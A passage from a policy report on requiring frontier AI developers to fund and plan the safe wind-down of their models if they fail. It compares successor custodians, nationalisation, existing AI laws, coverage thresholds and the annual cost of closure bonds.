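| A manager appointed by a court | Independent, with clear legal authority | Probably has never run a large AI model |
| A rival developer | Has the engineers and the security | Would see a competitor's secrets and might push customers to its own models |
| A cloud company | May already be serving the model | May also be a creditor, an investor or a competitor |
| The state | Can pay and act when nobody else will | May lack the staff, and has political aims of its own |

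UKCloud's case suggests that two of these options can work together. The court put an official receiver in charge, and managers from the accounting firm EY ran the business. For an AI developer, an independent closure manager could control the fund and make the decisions, while a cloud company that already serves the model keeps it running. That would avoid moving the weights in the first few weeks, when the risk of a leak or a mistake is greatest.

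The successor should sign a contract before launch, since otherwise it could refuse to take over when the developer fails. It should also take part in a rehearsal at least once a year. The plan should name a second choice, because a slump that ruins the developer might also weaken the first, for example if it is a cloud company that had lent to the developer. A cloud company that is owed money would also have a motive to inflate the bill, so its contract should fix the price of computing in advance.

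### Should the state take over a failed laboratory?

Schneier and Sanders want the US government to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if investors give up on them. The companies' research would move to national laboratories under congressional oversight, while public utilities would run the computing and charge regulated prices. Schneier and Sanders consider the companies too valuable to the public to lose, and point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

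Public ownership would solve some of the problems described above. The weights would stay in one place, nobody would have to find a qualified bidder within weeks, and customers could keep their service. But Schneier and Sanders would also set pay at civil service levels and let staff who object leave. In the first months after a failure, those staff may be the only people who know how to run the system safely. The government would also both operate and regulate the models, a conflict that has already caused trouble in offshore drilling.

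The other objection is that companies behave differently if they expect a rescue. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI benefits from seeming too important to fail, whether or not a bailout comes, because the impression reassures investors and helps the company win favourable policies. When OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" in late 2025, the White House ruled out a bailout and the company backed away from the idea.

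Leicht doubts that a rescue would happen. OpenAI employs few people compared with the carmakers that the government saved in 2008 and 2009, AI is unpopular with voters, and other companies could reuse much of the computing capacity and talent. That reuse would help investors and the wider economy more than customers. A rival can start using a failed developer's chips within weeks, but a hospital that relied on the developer's model would still have to replace it.

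A government can protect a service without protecting the company's owners. Britain did this with UKCloud, and a wind-down fund would do the same with the developer's money instead of the taxpayer's. If the state had to add money, the law could require shareholders to lose their stake first and let the government recover its spending from any later sale. Lenders would still benefit if public money kept the business valuable enough to sell, so the state should be repaid before them.

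## Which developers a rule would bind, and what it would cost them

No AI law in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union appears to require a developer to set aside money to shut down a model, buy insurance or plan for the developer's failure. AI laws in these places already single out the largest developers for other duties, so a legislature could borrow their definitions.

### What the law requires in December 2026

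California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Schwarcz and Wolff note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that the law caps penalties at $1 million.

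California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut down a model. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would only have required them to disclose whether they had that ability, according to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the same published framework and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and neither the framework nor the reports have to cover closing a model. Large developers must also tell the state who owns them and file again when their ownership changes, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. This duty would help with a wind-down. The new state office that receives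 these filings can also add reporting requirements. It could perhaps use that power to request a wind-down plan, but probably not to collect a deposit.

The EU's AI Act and its code of practice require developers of the most powerful models to assess risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The code also requires developers to give the staff who manage these risks enough money and computing power. A line in an ordinary budget would satisfy that requirement, as it would the ISO standard.

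The main bill in the US Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors. The framework would have to cover topics such as protecting model weights and responding to incidents, but not insolvency.

The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would block state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that no federal law uses that phrase, so nobody knows how courts would read it. The draft exempts "post-deployment activities", but a state wind-down fund would collect money before deployment to pay for work afterward, so a developer could challenge it under such a law.

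### Orders to withdraw a model

Governments have several ways to take a model off the market, but none provides money to do it safely. The US government used export controls against Fable 5 in June. Bullock calls such authorities ad hoc and potentially legally questionable. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and has been able to enforce this with fines since August 2026. A team of 36 people handles enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. A Senate draft from September would let the US government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

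Developers and campaigners disagree about how much power the government should have to block or recall models. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let senior officials recall a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Anthropic, in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), accepts that an agency might restrict models already in use in extreme cases, and suggests requiring the agency to go through the courts. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have a federal agency test models before release but leave the decision to the developer, which could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

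A 72-hour recall would cost a developer three days of sales. A recall lasting months could bankrupt a company that depends on one model, and the government would then have caused the failure that the wind-down fund has to pay for. A law that lets the government recall models should therefore require an inspection of the developer's fund whenever a recall lasts more than, say, 30 days.

### Proposals for bonds and exit plans

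None of these three blueprints addresses what happens if a developer fails. Anthropic comes closest in a passage on cybersecurity, where it calls for vendors of software used in critical infrastructure to publish end-of-life dates and for a funded programme to replace old systems. These proposals could easily extend to AI models, but Anthropic doesn't discuss vendors that go out of business.

No published proposal appears to combine a closure fund with a plan for moving users and cleaning up incidents. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) comes closest. It proposes that developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans with a public registry, stating what events would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They would also put up bonds or insurance, which they would forfeit if a declared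 event occurred and they didn't act.

The threat of losing its bond would give a developer a reason to keep its word while it still had money. But Mengesha doesn't set an amount, and treats forfeiture as a penalty without reserving the money for closure work. An insolvent developer might be unable to afford that work, and taking its bond would help only if somebody then spent the money on the plan.

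Other proposals contain parts of a wind-down rule. ControlAI, a campaign group, would require shutdown procedures before a developer could get a licence to train a large model. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could make catastrophe bonds a condition of a licence, though these would cover disasters, not routine closures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make frontier developers liable for catastrophes whether or not they were at fault. The bill doesn't require them to hold any insurance or security, so a victim could win a case against a company that has no money to pay the damages.

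### Where to draw the line

Most existing definitions combine the computing used to train a model, measured in individual calculations, with a test of the company's size.

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500m a year |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | Over 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of AI spending |
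| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | Over 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of AI spending |
| Anthropic | Over 10²⁵ | AI revenue over $500m or AI research spending over $1bn a year |
| ARI | At least 10²⁶ | At least $100m spent on training in the past year |

Which developers a wind-down rule covers depends heavily on whether its criteria are joined by "and" or "or". A laboratory that had spent $5 billion in three years and earned $40 million would fall outside both of the FRONTIER Act's categories, although it is the kind of company most likely to run out of money. Anthropic's version would cover the laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion on research in a year.

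In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that training compute is a poor guide to risk. OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024 but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It is also hard to decide what compute to count, for example whether to include failed training runs or the compute used to generate training data. They would regulate the company as a whole, and give $1 billion of annual spending on AI research as an example of a threshold.

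Compute is an even worse guide to closure costs. A huge model with a thousand customers could cost less to shut down than a smaller one with 50 million users. The table below applies five possible thresholds to four kinds of company.

| Line | A rich conglomerate, such as Google | A loss-making laboratory | A small firm building on another's model | An open-weight developer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
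| Training compute | Covered | Covered | Exempt, unless it retrains the model heavily | Covered on paper, but hard to check |
| Revenue | Covered | Exempt until sales grow | Exempt | Often exempt, because the model is free |
| Number of users | Covered | Covered once it is popular | Covered if its app is popular | Exempt; nobody can count who runs a download |
| Use in critical services | Covered if hospitals, say, rely on it | Covered on the same terms | Covered, though it can't keep the model running | Hard to apply, since the customer may run its own copy |
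| The whole company's AI spending | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Covered if it publishes accounts |

A company's AI spending is the best basis for deciding whether the rule covers it, because that would include a laboratory before it has much revenue. The amount of security the company has to post should depend on the cost of serving its model. A conglomerate would be covered but could comply cheaply with a promise from its parent company. Use in critical services is better suited to setting the length of a transition than to deciding coverage, since a developer may not know that a hospital depends on its model.

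A spending threshold of $1 billion would probably have missed Character.ai, despite its 21 million user accounts. A separate threshold for consumer services, such as 10 million monthly users, would cover companies like it. They would need to plan for returning data and supporting users, even if their services ran on another company's model.

Most small firms use models they don't own, so they can't close or preserve them. The Future of Life Institute's liability proposal exempts independent companies that build on somebody else's model, and a wind-down rule could similarly exempt them from funding the model's closure. They should still be responsible for their own customers' data and their agents' access keys.

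A rule would be hardest to enforce against foreign developers that release open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute would make them liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after a release, but collecting from a company with no local assets would be difficult. A regulator can demand a bond from a foreign company that wants to sell access to its model, but has no such leverage over one that only posts the files online. The rule could instead cover cloud companies that sell access to those models. They have their own copies, so they could keep serving customers after the original developer failed.

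### What the security would cost each year

The offshore oil figures give a first estimate of what a bond might cost. The planned rollback would save companies about $484 million a year on $6.9 billion of security, or about 7 percent:

$484m ÷ $6,900m = 7.0%

At that rate, the $267.5 million fund in the worked example would cost about $19 million a year. The estimate may be slightly low, because the proposal would remove only $6.2 billion of the security. Dividing by that sum instead gives a rate of 7.8 percent, or about $21 million a year.

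| Basis for the rate | Yearly rate | Cost of a $267.5m fund |
|---|---|---|
| Surety bonds for coal mines | 1% to 2% | $2.7m to $5.4m |
| Offshore companies rated just below investment grade | About 4% to 5% | $11m to $13m |
| Offshore companies overall | 7% to 8% | $19m to $21m |
| Cash in trust, as assumed earlier | 8% | $21m |
| Proposed AI catastrophe bonds | 10% to 14% | $27m to $37m |

The second row comes from the offshore regulator's estimate that excusing these companies from providing roughly $300 million to $350 million of security would save $13.7 million in premiums. This suggests the overall offshore rate is high partly because many of the companies are small and financially weak.

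Sureties might charge AI developers more because they have no record of AI closures, several developers could fail at once, and a failed developer, unlike a failed oil company, leaves no oil to sell. If sureties demanded full collateral, the developer would have to tie up cash as well as pay a premium. But the price could be lower because closing a hosted model should take months, while an offshore platform may stand for decades. A developer with strong revenue might get a rate closer to coal's.

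Part of the premium covers a risk that the public now bears without compensation. If the developer had a 3 percent chance of failing each year and its closure used up the whole fund, the expected payout would be $8 million a year. The other $11 million of the $19 million premium would be the extra cost of having a surety bear the risk.

The expense would be noticeable but small for the largest developers. OpenAI's fund would be about $4.5 billion, based on its serving costs in the first quarter of 2026. Security at 7 percent of that amount would cost $315 million a year, or 1.4 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue for that quarter.

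### Barriers to entry

A smaller developer could pay a much larger share of its revenue. Suppose it spends $2 million a month serving its model and its customers pay 1.6 times that, as OpenAI's did, for revenue of about $38 million a year. Three months of service, staff and help for customers might cost $10 million. If it also had to put up as much as the larger developer for guarding the weights ($20 million) and for incidents ($25 million), its fund would be $62.5 million. Security would cost it $4.4 million a year, more than 11 percent of its revenue.

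Having to set aside wind-down funds would be a serious barrier to entry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes a similar point about certification. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers and staff to handle it, but start-ups may not. Critics fear that safety rules will entrench the biggest companies. In Texas, the bonding rule drove out many small oil operators, though the ones that left were the worst.

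Most of the burden in this example comes from two fixed sums that a smaller developer may not need. If its model has no unusually dangerous skills, it could delete the weights at closure instead of guarding them. If its agents can reach only a few outside systems, $5 million might cover incidents. The fund would then be $17.5 million, and security would cost $1.2 million a year, about 3 percent of revenue. A regulator should therefore base both sums on what the model can do rather than set a flat minimum.

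### Moving abroad and idle capital

A developer would gain little by moving its headquarters if the duty depended on where its customers were. The RAISE Act already applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a company in London can't avoid it while selling there. A developer could refuse to serve the place with the rule, so one small state acting alone might lose access to some models. The risk would be smaller with a national or EU-wide rule, because few developers would give up so many customers to save 1 or 2 percent of revenue.

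Free models from abroad are a stronger reason to worry about competition, because their developers might pay nothing while domestic rivals paid for financial security. Charging the cloud companies that host these models would narrow the gap, but customers who run their own copies would still avoid the cost.

The strength of the objection to idle capital depends on how the developer posts the money. At the $5 an hour quoted earlier for the newest chips, $267.5 million would rent about 6,100 of them for a year, so a developer forced to leave that sum in a trust could reasonably complain. A $19 million bond premium would rent only about 430. This is another reason to prefer the mix of cash and surety bonds proposed earlier.

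### A bond as permission to take risks

After Texas required oil operators to post bonds, violations of water-protection rules fell. This is some evidence against the concern that managers who have paid for cleanup in advance may feel entitled to cause damage, and that the regulator may become less vigilant. But the Texas operators still had to follow every other safety rule, and an AI law would also have to keep developers' other safety obligations in force.

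The greater danger is that legislators will offer developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for posting a bond. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would shield frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they also met a second condition, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill doesn't involve a closure fund, but a legislature could combine one with a liability shield. Under such a deal, the developer in the earlier example of corrupted files would have set aside $50 million for incidents and avoided claims for $3 billion of lost business.

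Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause unless the law also makes them liable. The same is true of a bond that covers only cleanup. A wind-down law should state that posting financial security is no defence in court and doesn't count as passing a safety test. ARI and Anthropic take this position on compliance with their own proposed rules.

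### Phased payments and plans without funds

A new developer could post its fund in stages without leaving the early risks uncovered. In the worked example, staff, security for the weights and the incident reserve come to $80 million, including the contingency. The developer could post that before launch and add the other $187.5 million, for continued service and migration help, as customers arrived. At 7 percent, its first payments would be $5.6 million a year.

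The regulator should tie the later payments to the number of customers. The 2024 offshore rule used a three-year timetable instead, with the poor results described earlier. Established developers shouldn't get a phase-in, because they can move millions of existing users to a new model in a day.

Very small firms could file a plan without posting any money. The plan would list their data, access keys and suppliers, and name the people who would contact customers. This would cost little, but experience with banks suggests that such plans can become mere paperwork. Zhang (2026) observes that in the panic of March 2023, "nobody seemed to bother" with the living wills that large banks had spent years preparing. *OCC's Gould Takes Aim At Resolution Planning 'Industry'* (Hill, 2026) reports that a senior US bank regulator has since suggested ending some of the filings.

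A yearly test would make a small firm's plan more useful. The firm could move a few volunteers to another model, export their data, cancel a test agent's keys, and fix whatever went wrong. It could also pay a small fee into a shared fund. If 1,000 firms each paid $5,000 a year, they would raise $5 million a year, enough for ten closures at $500,000 each.

### Bonds for data-centre sites

AI companies already have to guarantee some money for buildings and power lines. Since 2025, the utility AEP Ohio has required operators of new data centres to show they can pay for the electricity capacity they reserve, and to pay an exit fee if they cancel. This protects other customers from paying for power lines that nobody uses. A county could also require a bond for demolishing an abandoned data centre, as many do for wind and solar farms.

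These guarantees should stay separate from a wind-down fund, because the company that owns the building often isn't the one that developed the model, and the model can move to another site. A demolition bond can't be used to pay engineers to stop an agent, so a developer shouldn't be able to count it towards its fund. If the building and the developer close at the same time, the model's custodian needs time to remove or erase the disks before anyone clears the site.
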